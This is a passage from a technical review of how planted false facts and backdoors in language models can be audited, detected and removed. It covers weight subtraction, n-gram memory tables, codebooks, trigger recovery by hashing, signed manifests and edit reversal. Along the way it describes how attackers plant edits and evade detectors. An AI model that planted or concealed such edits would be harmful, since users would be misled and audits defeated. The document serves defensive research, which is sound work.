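Subtraction still helps, because a strong change can stand out from the rest of the difference. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the 20 strongest components of the change to each of two matrices in every layer. While the model is in use, they flag any input whose hidden states line up unusually well or badly with these components. Across nine kinds of fine-tuned backdoor, this flagged 93% to 100% of triggered inputs and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. The method can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor, because it detects a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

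An auditor can also translate the strongest components into words. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Two of them made the model bring up whales, one in response to a fixed string and the other in response to any prompt about classical music. For each component, they estimated how the later layers would transform its output and which tokens this would make more likely. A word describing the hidden behaviour appeared among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 tests. But they knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to pick it out of a list that, for the fixed-string whale backdoor, begins "whale", "the", "for".

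They also trained a harmless control for each backdoor, using the same prompts with normal answers. One backdoor, installed with LoRA, made the model comply with harmful requests. Words typical of refusals ranked high in its list, but they ranked just as high for the control. Those words therefore showed that the fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared the models' hidden states and outputs on ordinary text. The output comparison, a method from *Diff Mining* (2026), worked as well as any other method on the unmodified backdoors. But an attacker who expects a particular comparison can prepare for it, and no single method worked against every attempt at evasion.

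Goel and colleagues instead trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it was changed. They created 4,760 small changes to a model, each of which made it refer to a hidden topic when a three-digit code appeared, and kept 100 for testing. On a five-point scale for naming the topic, Qwen3 4B scored 4.76 with the adapter and 1.38 when asked 20 ordinary questions without it. Adapters trained to report the code rather than the topic found none of the 100 codes in any of five models. The topic adapter was also nearly useless for summarising changes that had taught the model a news story, scoring 1.25, so an auditor would need to know roughly what kind of change to expect.

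These test models are probably easier to read than real ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such traces in 33 models, each trained for one narrow purpose, and warns that broader training would leave much weaker ones. It is also unclear whether any of these methods can pick out a knowledge edit in a fine-tuned model. For ROME edits, translation into words looks like the most promising method, because the output direction of the change is the residual r, which the editor computed to promote the planted answer.

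### Quantised copies

To save memory, publishers often quantise a model, which means rounding each weight to one of a small number of evenly spaced values. *CACHE-UK* (2026) gives the step between these values as R / (2ᵇ − 1), where R is the range of the weights and b is the number of bits. A 4-bit model has 15 steps across the range and an 8-bit model has 255, so the 4-bit steps are 17 times as wide. If an auditor subtracts a full-precision original from a 4-bit suspect model, nearly every weight shows a rounding error, and these errors can be larger than the edit.

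An auditor who knows how the publisher quantised the suspect model can quantise the clean copy the same way and subtract its weights from the suspect model's. Unedited weights cancel out. The edit is visible only where it changed a weight enough to round to a different value. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes this condition for small changes in general.

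An edit can survive rounding even if all its entries are smaller than one step, because a weight close to a rounding boundary needs only a small change to round differently. *CACHE-UK* states that such an edit disappears completely, which is too strong. If the step is 0.1 and an edit adds 0.01 to every weight, about one weight in ten will round differently. Each of these moves by a full step while its neighbours don't change, so the difference loses its low rank and the search for subjects becomes much less reliable. If rounding does remove an edit completely, the edit can't affect the quantised model's answers, because the edited and clean copies then have identical weights.

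### Missing or compromised originals

Auditors often have no original to compare with. The developer of a proprietary model may keep every version private, and a publisher may release only the final, fine-tuned one. *Diff Mining* describes an exercise that suggests this makes an audit much harder. Teams had to find out what was wrong with a model that had learned to exploit 52 hidden biases in the system that scored its answers. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. According to Goel and colleagues, the rules denied them the original model. Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for strong components in the suspect model's weights alone, which detected backdoors perfectly in some models but hardly better than chance in others.

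A compromised original is worse than none, because the comparison can make an edited model look clean. If an insider edited the model before its release, the publisher's file contains the same edit, and subtracting it from the suspect model gives zero. If an auditor compares a fine-tuned model with a base model that somebody had already edited, the planted change largely cancels out and only the fine-tuning remains visible. Yet results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model may well have inherited the falsehood.

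Cryptographic checks can confirm that a copy is the file the publisher released, but not that the publisher's file is harmless. An auditor who suspects an insider could compare the model with a release from before the insider had access. The differences would then include all the changes from the developer's legitimate training since that release, so the auditor would face the same problem as with a fine-tuned model.

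## Do separate slots make malicious edits easier to find?

Subtracting a clean copy from a suspect model shows which dense weights changed. To learn what the change does, an auditor also needs the editor's formula or another way to interpret the difference. Separate slots could simplify both steps. An auditor can list them, compare each one with its original, switch it off to see which answers change, and delete it without touching the rest of the model. But an attacker can edit the dense weights instead, and a slot that the model reads for almost no inputs is hard to notice in testing.

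A short search of research preprints found no published test of a detector for malicious table rows, memory-layer slots or codebook entries. The evidence is therefore indirect, drawn from experiments on editing and attacks and from calculations based on how the lookups work.

### One row and one column per edit

The one-neuron edit of Sutton and colleagues overwrites part of an existing feed-forward layer. They also designed a separate place for such edits, the jet-pack block, which a developer inserts about halfway through a model to correct many answers at once. It computes

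J(x) = x + W₂ f(W₁ ρ(x) + b)

Here x is the hidden state, f turns negative numbers into zero, and ρ subtracts the average hidden state of some general text and rescales the result to length 1. Each edit has one row of W₁, which detects its prompt, and one entry of b, which sets how close the match must be. It also has one column of W₂, which is the vector to add. In Llama 3 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, an edit takes up 8,193 numbers, and in a block with 1,000 edits, W₁ has 1,000 rows.

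An auditor can count these edits and remove any of them by deleting its row, entry and column, while the others keep working. The model then returns to its original answer for the affected prompt, because the block adds nothing when no detector activates. Overwriting a neuron in an existing layer destroys its original weights, so undoing that edit exactly requires a clean copy of them.

Sutton and colleagues also describe a check for edits that interfere with each other. Multiplying W₁ by its transpose gives the dot product of every pair of rows, and a large value off the diagonal means one edit's prompt could activate another's detector. In tests with 1,000 and 4,000 simultaneous corrections, this rarely happened except in the early layers of Mamba. An auditor could use the same check to find two edits triggered by the same question, such as a correction and a falsehood meant to override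 it.

They argue that GRACE's codebook is a variant of the same mechanism. GRACE checks whether a hidden state lies within a certain distance of a stored key, while the jet-pack block checks whether a dot product is large enough. For two vectors a and b of length 1, these are the same test, because

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 a·b

The experiments required a dot product of at least 0.995, which corresponds to a distance of at most 0.1. GRACE still differs because it replaces the layer's output instead of adding to it, and adjusts its radii as edits accumulate.

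A codebook entry is as easy to count and delete as a jet-pack row. Developers will use a separate block if they want others to be able to check their corrections, but an attacker can hide an equivalent edit in an ordinary feed-forward layer and has good reason to do so.

If a codebook contains a malicious entry, the auditor may be able to discover the planted answer without knowing the question. The stored value produces that answer, so the auditor could insert the value while the model processes an unrelated prompt and read the output. This idea is untested, and the answer might come out garbled because later layers also draw on the rest of the prompt. But it would need no clean copy of the model and, unlike EditScope, no training.

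### Tracing a wrong answer back to an edit

Cai and colleagues index each vector they add to n-gram memory by the exact phrase that activates it, which makes the store of added vectors even easier to read than a codebook. Anyone who opened it would see the name Danielle Darrieux beside a vector. Even after 2,000 edits, the store was small enough for a person to skim.

Switching off a fact's own vectors undid most of these edits, as described earlier. An investigator could also start from a wrong answer and check which vectors the model read. In a further analysis, the model read at least one of the edited fact's own vectors for 98% of 4,000 reworded questions about the edited facts. The edits also made the model get 567 questions about neighbouring facts wrong, and it read at least one updated vector for 92% of those. When it read none, its answers went from right to wrong only 0.28% of the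 time. A system that logs which vectors it reads could therefore give the investigator a short list of suspect vectors for most wrong answers caused by an edit.

In 80% of the 567 cases, the only updated vectors that the model read when answering the question belonged to edits about other facts. Without the log, an investigator would have little reason to connect those edits with the wrong answer.

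Deleting a vector rarely affects other edits. After 5,000 edits, only 285 of 22,778 vectors were shared by more than one fact, although 433 facts depended on those shared vectors. An ordinary n-gram table separates facts much less cleanly, because many phrases share each row.

### Recovering a trigger from changed rows

Shared rows make it harder to delete an edit cleanly, but they don't stop an auditor from finding what activates it. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the auditor can hash every possible short phrase and see which ones map to a changed row.

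Fogel and colleagues did not carry out such an audit, but their small model is simple enough that we can calculate how well it would work. The calculations below assume that each hash function spreads phrases evenly over the rows and independently of the other hash functions.

The model has four layers with four tables each, two for 2-grams and two for 3-grams. Each table has 8,191 rows, for a total of 131,056. The most successful attack changed 72 rows: five in each 2-gram table and four in each 3-gram table. An auditor with a clean copy would find all 72 immediately by subtraction.

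The auditor then looks for the phrases that map to the changed rows. The vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, so there are one million possible 2-grams. The auditor hashes each one and keeps those that land on a changed row in both 2-gram tables of one layer. An unrelated 2-gram matches by chance with probability (5/8,191)², which gives about 0.4 false matches on average across the million. The trigger's own five 2-grams always match. If the trigger is ABCDEF, the auditor is left with AB, BC, CD, DE and EF, and perhaps one unrelated 2-gram. Each of the trigger's pairs starts with the last token of the pair before it, so the auditor can link them to recover the whole trigger.

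The auditor can confirm the result by checking that ABC, BCD, CDE and DEF map to changed rows in the 3-gram tables. Also requiring a match in a second layer would reduce the expected number of stray 2-grams from 0.4 to about one in seven million. Finally, the auditor types the trigger into the suspect model, which gives the attacker's answer 96.6% of the time.

A measurement by Fogel and colleagues supports the assumption about the hash functions. In their sample of ordinary inputs, 42.0% read at least one of the 72 rows, and the average was 0.55 reads per input. Even, independent hashing predicts 42.3% and an average of 0.55 for an input of 64 tokens, which contains 63 2-grams and 62 3-grams. If all four layers used the same hash functions, the average would be the same, but only about 13% of inputs would read a changed row.

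The audit should work even better on a large model. With c changed rows in each table, a vocabulary of V tokens and M rows per table, the expected number of stray 2-grams is

(c V / M)²

Cheng and colleagues report that Engram's merging step reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%, to about 99,000. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about 16 million rows per table on average. With those numbers and five changed rows per table, the expected number of strays is about 0.001. The auditor would have to hash about ten billion 2-grams, which one computer could easily do. Because of the merging, the result would show the trigger's words but not details such as capitalization.

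An auditor would recover less of the wording of a planted fact than of a six-token trigger. If the edit covers only the 2-gram and 3-gram that end at the subject's name, the auditor recovers three tokens, such as "the Space Needle", and still has to find out which claim about the subject changed. Recovering subjects from dense weights leaves the same problem and also requires a list of candidate subjects, whereas with separate slots the auditor can try every pair of tokens.

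### Slots with learned keys

This approach fails for memory layers that choose their slots by comparing a query with learned keys. An auditor with a clean copy of the model can see that a slot has changed, but can't work out from the slot's number which phrases select it. The only way to find out is to run texts through the model and log which slots each one uses. Sparse memory finetuning already counts how often each slot is used. But if none of the auditor's texts concerns the planted subject, the log will show nothing unusual.

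Comparing only the values would also miss some changes. In a layer with product keys, each half-key helps address many slots, so altering one could change which slots the model reads without changing any values.

GRACE's keys are hidden states, so an auditor also has to test them against candidate prompts. The image codebook of Guo and colleagues is an exception, because an auditor could test candidate patches directly against its entries. But the harmless entries that improve the model's accuracy on sketches have the same form as the malicious ones, so an auditor can't tell from a list of entries which ones are malicious.

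### Edits that change no rows

Auditing the rows will not detect an attack that leaves them unchanged. Fogel and colleagues carried out such attacks by changing only the fusion parameters. One of these, on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, is the only demonstration of a backdoor in a full-size model's own n-gram memory.

Comparing the model with a clean copy still reveals the change. A comparison of Qwen's original and altered files found differences only in the six arrays that had been attacked. But no hash function links the millions of numbers in those arrays to a phrase.

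The lookup might still help the auditor, because the vector that enters W_V in an n-gram module comes straight from the table. In a dense layer, the vectors that enter a matrix depend on the whole context, so nobody can list them all. An auditor could multiply the rows for each 2-gram by the change in W_V and rank the 2-grams by how far the output moves. Khilar's method does something similar with single tokens in fine-tuned models. The search found no attempt to apply it to n-gram memory, and it might not work, because training W_V on the attack probably also changes its output for many ordinary phrases.

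Editing table rows alone can be enough to plant a false fact. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) stores personal information, such as the name of a user's doctor, by rewriting rows in small Engram models with up to 1.22 billion parameters, leaving the backbone and fusion parameters unchanged. With two facts written at a time, the largest model recalled 99.2% of them when asked directly. Li's aim is to personalise an assistant, but the method would store a false fact just as well, and a row audit should catch that kind of edit. However, the one attempt to build a backdoor from rows alone gave a weak result.

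### One fact in many rows

Li's models apply eight hash functions to the 2-gram and eight to the 3-gram at the end of a phrase, so a fact needs 16 rows. A question that ends in different words needs up to 16 more, and Li writes rows for every rewording users are likely to try. A fact with five wordings could occupy 80 rows. The 4.6 vectors EngramEdit adds per fact would correspond to about 19 rows in LongCat's own tables, which use four hash functions for each n-gram length.

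If the auditor has a clean copy for comparison, the extra rows help, because each one is another chance to confirm which phrase the attacker chose. Otherwise, the auditor has to consider every row, and DeepSeek's model has 768 million. Switching rows off one at a time does little to narrow the search, because it has a visible effect only if the test question makes the model read that row, and the auditor still doesn't know which question to ask.

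An auditor who already suspects that facts about a subject were edited can calculate which memory rows that subject uses and switch them all off together. If the model's answer changes, the original answer depended on the memory. That is weak evidence of tampering, because the memory also supplies many true answers.

Planted rows might also look unusual. In Li's largest model, writing a fact raised the gate at the trigger from 0.02 to 0.99, while the gate stayed near 0.04 elsewhere. Cai and colleagues allowed their change to the memory's output to be up to 32 times as long as the output itself, but they don't report the typical length. An auditor could look for phrases that open the gate unusually far, or for rows with unusually large values. Neither study tested such a detector, and the gates in Fogel and colleagues' backdoored model did not move in a consistent direction.

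The layer to check first differs between the studies. Li's facts worked in the later of two memory layers, but recall fell to about a quarter when the same facts went into the earlier one. In the backdoored model, almost the whole effect came from the first memory layer. Restoring that layer's clean output around the trigger reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.12%, while restoring any other layer's output left it above 94%.

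### When changes are routine

The audit of changed rows is useful only if rows have no good reason to differ from the clean copy. But developers are interested in editable memory because they can update it often, and if they do, a changed row is no longer a warning sign.

Li's server keeps each user's rows in a separate store, writes them into the table when a request arrives, runs the model and then restores the original rows. An auditor who compared the table with a clean copy between requests would find no difference, and would have to inspect the stores instead. For a million users with 100 facts each, the stores would contain about 1.6 billion rows.

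This arrangement limits the harm, because one user's rows are never in the table during another user's request, but a false fact in a set shared by a whole company would reach everyone at the company. If two sets contain facts with the same trigger words, the fact written last replaces the other, so a malicious entry could displace a correct one without increasing the total number of changed rows.

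In such a system, the auditor needs a detector that judges each update by its content, and when malicious updates are rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service makes 10,000 updates, one of which is malicious. The detector catches 95% of malicious updates and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. On average it will raise about 100 false alarms and 0.95 real ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Requiring a second detector of the same quality to flag the update too could bring the rate that low, but only if the two made their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both examine the same rows.

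A person could check 100 alarms if each were a readable sentence. But table rows are numbers, so the reviewer would need a record of what each update was meant to store, or a way to make the model output it as text.

The closest research concerns AI agents that save notes as text and search them later. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes a detector that takes about two milliseconds to check each new entry for anything unusual. It can miss poisoned entries that use synonyms, needs examples containing the trigger to catch one well-known attack, and was tested mainly on 1,000 artificial entries.

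*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) identifies a more basic weakness in two kinds of defence. One looks for unusual entries, and the other checks a cryptographic signature that shows which component wrote each entry. Both fail when an attacker takes over a component with write permission, such as a plugin, because the false entry then has a valid signature and can look ordinary. The researchers confirmed this by testing one defence of each kind. Text notes should be the easier kind of memory to check, since a reviewer can read them.

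### Rows that tests seldom read

Isolating an edit in its own slot makes the edit easy to delete, but also hides it from ordinary tests. Li measured how well a model predicted unrelated text before and after learning each of 20 users' facts. When the facts were stored in LoRA adapters, the prediction error rose by an average of 1.78 bits per byte, more than tripling. When they were stored in table rows, it rose by 0.00005 bits per byte, which is too small a change for any general benchmark to register.

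On ordinary inputs, the small backdoored model often read a changed row by accident, but this almost never activated the backdoor. In a full-size table, even accidental reads would be rare. If an attacker changed 72 rows in DeepSeek's table and reads were spread evenly, the model would read at least one of them in only about 1 in 220 texts of 1,000 tokens. In practice, Cheng and colleagues note that a small fraction of n-grams accounts for the vast majority of lookups, so the model could read some rows thousands of times during a test and never reach the ones that a rare trigger uses.

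Lookup memory lets a tester measure this gap by logging every row that a set of test questions reads and listing the rest. A dense matrix allows no such list because every input uses all of it. DeepSeek's model has 768 million rows and reads 48 per token, so closing the gap by reading them all would take at least 16 million tokens of specially chosen text. Even reading every row might not trigger a backdoor, since the one in the small model needed most of its trigger's n-grams at once.

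### Who can write to the memory

Separate storage may also make an edit easier to plant. Fogel and colleagues argue that organisations protect a model's backbone with cryptographic checks and restricted access, but treat a memory table more like a cache or search index, which other systems routinely rewrite. They describe three ways an attacker could tamper with the table. A company might keep it in cloud storage with careless permissions. A model platform might offer it as a separate download and scan it for malware but not for changes in the model's behaviour. A pipeline might refresh it automatically, so an attacker who controlled the pipeline could change the table without triggering an alert.

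The researchers argue this point but don't measure it. They present no survey of how companies store memory tables, and the official guidance they cite on misconfigured storage is about computer security in general. They also say that their attack needs strictly less access than earlier ones, but that can be true only where the memory is stored separately, and it isn't in the Qwen model they attacked.

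The technology does encourage separate storage, though. Cheng and colleagues found that keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory slowed the model by less than 3%, and they suggest moving rarely used rows to solid-state drives. Fogel and colleagues mention that an attacker might alter a table in memory while the model is running, but they did not test this. An auditor who compared only the files on disk would miss such a change.

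Separate slots help most when the auditor has a clean copy and the attacker changed table rows, and least when the attacker changed fusion parameters. The table compares the main places an attacker can make an edit. Its entries for table rows and codebooks rest partly on the calculations and untested ideas above.

| Location of the edit | Auditor with a clean copy | Auditor without a clean copy |
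|---|---|---|
| Dense weights | Subtraction finds the changed matrices. For MEMIT and AlphaEdit, it also identified 94% to 99% of edited subjects from a list of candidates. | Some ROME edits leave signs in the weights, especially in older models. No test works for every edit. |
| Table rows | Subtraction finds the changed rows, and hashing every 2-gram should reveal the trigger or part of the subject's name. Routine updates make this much less useful. | Every row is a suspect. Unusual gates or values might help, but nobody has tested them as detectors. |
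| Fusion parameters | Subtraction finds the changed arrays, but no tested method gets from there to the trigger. | Inspecting the rows finds nothing. The auditor has to search for the trigger by questioning the model. |
| Codebook | Comparison shows every new entry. Finding what activates an entry usually requires candidate prompts. | The auditor can still list, switch off and delete entries, and may be able to read the planted answers. Harmless and malicious entries have the same form. |

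## What can be done before loading a model and after finding an edit?

Before loading a model, a user can check that its files are the ones the publisher released. The user doesn't need a list of suspect facts or any knowledge of editing methods, and the check detects any change made to the files after publication, even to a single neuron. It can't show that the publisher's own files were clean. If the owner finds an edit later, the simple way to remove it is to restore a clean copy, because removal is unreliable without one.

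### How a signed manifest works

The check uses a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so changing one weight changes the fingerprint of the file that contains it. The hash functions in an n-gram table, by contrast, send many phrases to the same row.

As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the publisher first hashes every file in the model to produce a manifest, a list of each file's path and hash. The publisher then signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else has. The signature is needed because an attacker who could replace the model could also replace the manifest, but couldn't sign the new one without the key.

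The user first checks the signature with the publisher's public key, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. If any file is missing, added or changed, the user should reject the model. Added files matter because some attacks leave the original files unchanged. For example, an attacker can install a malicious codebook by adding only a new file of entries and some code to read it.

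*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such manifests, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). One signature covers the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Including the tokenizer is useful for n-gram memory, because a different split would make the model read different rows.

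Fogel and colleagues tested a verifier of this kind on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It accepted the clean checkpoint, rejected the one with their backdoor, and identified exactly the six arrays they had changed. They tested only one clean and one attacked checkpoint, but this matters less than it would for a statistical detector because the verifier checks for an exact hash match.

The attack changed only fusion parameters, so a company that hashed the backbone and the memory table but not the fusion parameters would have accepted the backdoored model. If the publisher distributes the memory separately, the manifest must also specify which backbone version the memory belongs to. Otherwise an attacker could combine a current backbone with an old table that contains a falsehood the publisher has since removed, and both files would have valid signatures.

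### What a valid signature can't show

A signature shows who signed a model, which helps only if the user knows whose signature to expect. The makers of PoisonGPT could have signed their model as "EleuterAI", and the signature would have been valid for that misspelt name. With Sigstore, a set of free signing tools, the user supplies the expected identity when running the OMS verification command. The user should look up that identity somewhere other than the download page.

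A model can also contain a malicious edit before anyone signs it. A developer with secure infrastructure might fine-tune a base model that already has one, then sign the result in good faith. Google (2025) therefore goes too far in stating that signing guarantees users can trust a model if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Attackers can also tamper with a model between training and release. Fogel and colleagues mention compromised model registries, malicious mirrors and build systems that convert models to another format, any of which could let an attacker alter the files and sign them again. Conversion is a particular problem because even legitimate conversion changes the files. A quantised copy never matches the original's manifest, so the user has to trust whoever converted it or repeat the conversion from a verified original.

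The verifier misses changes made to a memory table on a running server after the check. Hashing the table again in the server's memory could reveal such a change, as long as no legitimate update has also altered the table since then.

Sigstore reduces the risk of stolen keys by issuing a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. It also records each signature in a public log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, monitoring this log helps prevent a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it. The log doesn't help if the insider edits a model that the company then signs and releases as planned.

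### What model hubs offer

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. Users can download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then verify the model with an open-source tool. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's hub, Kaggle, has also integrated the OMS format. Maruseac and colleagues describe OMS as ready for adoption, but its software library, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is still labeled "alpha", meaning an early test version.

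Hugging Face offers three relevant checks, but none of them looks for knowledge edits:

- **Malware scans.** According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform scans every file each time someone uploads a change. The scanner looks for malicious software, whereas a knowledge edit only changes numbers.
- **Signed uploads.** Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that uploaders can sign their changes, which then carry a "Verified" badge. Without a signature, someone can upload changes under another person's name. But signing is optional, so a missing badge is not much of a warning.
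- **Checksums.** Hugging Face has a command that compares downloaded files with the hashes on its site. It can detect a damaged download or later tampering on the user's computer. If the uploader had already edited the model, however, the hashes will match the edited files. By default, the command only warns about missing or extra files, so the user should turn on the options that treat them as errors.

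A fuller record of how a developer made a model would help with some of these gaps. In a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif suggests a chain of signed statements from the training data to the model's outputs. Each statement would refer to the one before it, so a file altered between two stages would no longer match the signed record. An insider in charge of one stage could still sign a malicious edit as part of that stage. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard.

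Users can't learn from a signature what an edit does. Red Hat and Brno University of Technology began a project on this problem, *LLM Forensics*, in 2025. It has four aims: to find the traces that ROME-like edits leave in a model's parameters, to test whether existing security tools detect such edits, to develop criteria that separate malicious edits from legitimate ones, and to develop ways to detect and remove malicious edits. The project has not yet listed any publications. Separating malicious edits from legitimate ones looks the hardest, because a false fact and a genuine correction can produce the same kind of weight change.

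### Restoring, deleting or retraining

Restoring the original weights from a clean copy removes an edit completely. The owner can replace the whole model or only the matrices that changed. If legitimate fine-tuning has changed the same matrices, restoring them also undoes part of that work, so it may be simpler to fine-tune the clean copy again.

With n-gram memory, the owner should restore the table rows and the fusion parameters together. Restoring the table alone does not undo an attack that changed only the fusion parameters, and an owner who has found a few suspicious rows may not know which kind of attack it was.

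Deleting the edit works well, even without a clean copy, if the attacker added it as a separate item, such as a codebook entry or a row in a jet-pack block. But the owner has to find every entry for the planted fact, because different wordings may use different entries. Deletion is less suitable for ordinary n-gram tables, because the changed rows held useful values before the attack and other phrases share them. The owner should restore the old values instead of setting the rows to zero.

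General fine-tuning is the least reliable remedy, since both planted facts and backdoors have survived it. If the owner knows which fact is false, a second edit could restore the right answer. But this would leave the first change in the weights and would not affect other planted facts the owner hasn't found.

### Reversing an edit without a clean copy

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef and colleagues also tested a way to undo an edit using only the edited weights. The method removes the rank-one components with the largest singular values from the edited matrix. If the edit dominates those components, removing them should remove most of the edit.

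Removing the strongest component may not bring back the original answer. Suppose an edit changes the matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]] to [[10, 0], [0, 1]]. The strongest component is now [[10, 0], [0, 0]], and removing it leaves [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. The key (1, 0) returned (1, 0) before the edit and (10, 0) after it, but now it returns (0, 0), because the removal deleted the planted value and the original value in the same direction. In a real model, though, thousands of other components and many other layers may still supply the original answer.

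Youssef and colleagues edited one fact at a time and removed the strongest components from every edited matrix. For ROME, they tested 310 facts from CounterFact. They counted an answer as recovered if the model's next token matched the original model's. The table shows the best recovery rate for each combination. A dash means they give no exact figure.

| Editor | Model | Components removed | Original answer recovered | Planted answer remaining |
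|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94% | 1% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 14 | 80% | 2% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80% | 6% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 63% | 26% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 55% | 6% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 54 | 75% | 2% |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 1 | 74% | 0% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 1 | 71% | 1% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 475 | 81% | — |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,162 | 64% | — |

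The method is better at removing the planted answer than at recovering the original one. After a MEMIT edit to Qwen2.5, for example, the model gave neither answer in about 39% of cases.

Even the recovery rates may be too high, because one matching token doesn't always mean the fact is the same. The original Llama 3 continued "Concha Espina passed away at" with "the age of 70". After an AlphaEdit edit and its reversal, the continuation was "the age of 88". This counts as a recovery because both continuations begin with "the".

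Reversal also worked when the model contained many edits. After 1,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits, the best recovery rate was 59% for GPT-J, 67% for Mistral and 47% for Qwen2.5. For AlphaEdit, the rates were 81% for GPT-2 XL and 63% for Llama 3, almost the same as for single edits. Making the 1,000 edits in ten successive batches gave similar results.

An owner without a clean copy would find it hard to choose how many components to remove. Youssef and colleagues found the best number by comparing the results with the original model's answers, which such an owner doesn't have. The choice hardly matters for ROME, because removing 15 components was within about one percentage point of the best result in all four models. It matters a great deal for MEND, where removing one component from each edited matrix in GPT-J recovered 71% of the original answers but removing two recovered only 11%. The owner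 also has to know which matrices to treat, and these are hard to identify in newer models such as Llama 3.

### Effects on the rest of the model

Reversing a ROME edit seems to do little general damage. Youssef and colleagues tested edited copies of Llama 3 before and after removing 15 components, using six tests that included general knowledge, grammar and sentiment. Average scores were about the same after the reversal and varied less between copies. The researchers did not compare these scores with the original model's, but a single ROME edit usually changes such scores very little.

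They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the original model's on questions about the edited facts. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Reversing ROME edits reduced the divergence from 10.07 to 0.60 in Llama 3 and from 8.99 to 1.53 in Qwen2.5, so Qwen2.5 remained further from its original behaviour.

The effect of reversing AlphaEdit edits is much less certain. A feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 has at most 4,096 components, so removing 2,162 takes out more than half of them, including the strongest. AlphaEdit changes five matrices, and the reversal method removes this many components from each. Youssef and colleagues did not test the model's general ability after such a large removal. An owner who tries this reversal should test the model thoroughly before using it again.

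These experiments reversed planted facts, not backdoors. Removing a handful of components might leave part of a BadEdit backdoor behind, and GPT-6 Astra's scattered changes may not appear among the strongest components. Without knowing the trigger, the owner would also struggle to confirm that the reversal had worked. If the owner suspects a backdoor and has no clean copy, replacing the model with one from a trusted source is safer.

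### Checks for a downloaded model

Someone who has downloaded a model can work through these steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Look up the publisher's exact name independently, then verify the signature and every file. If there is no signature, compare the hashes with those on the original publisher's page.
2. If someone has modified or converted the model, get the original and compare the weights, including any memory table and fusion parameters. Look for changes that the uploader's description doesn't explain.
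3. Ask about the facts that matter most for the intended use, in several wordings, and check the answers against a reliable source. If there is a clean copy, put the same questions to both models.
4. If outsiders will be able to write part of the input, as with loan applications, run a trigger scanner too.
5. If any of these checks reveals an edit, go back to a clean copy. Use reversal only for planted facts and only when no clean copy exists.

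### Checks for regular memory updates

Someone who updates an n-gram memory regularly expects rows to change, so a simple comparison with the previous version isn't enough. But the operator can calculate in advance which rows each update should change. The following order makes use of this:

1. Record each update as a readable sentence, with its source and the person who approved it. Check the sentence before writing anything to the table.
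2. Keep the previous table, fusion parameters and backbone as a signed set.
3. Apply the updates to a separate copy. Calculate which rows they should change, and reject the new table if any other row differs. The fusion parameters should be identical to the previous version.
4. Question the updated model about the new facts and closely related ones. This can catch a row whose contents don't match the approved sentence.
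5. Sign the new table together with the version of the backbone it belongs to. Keep the signing key away from the system that writes the updates, or an attacker who controls that system can sign a malicious table as well.
6. Verify the files when the server loads them, and check the table in the server's memory from time to time.
7. If a false entry gets through, go back to the last good table and reapply only the updates that pass a fresh review.
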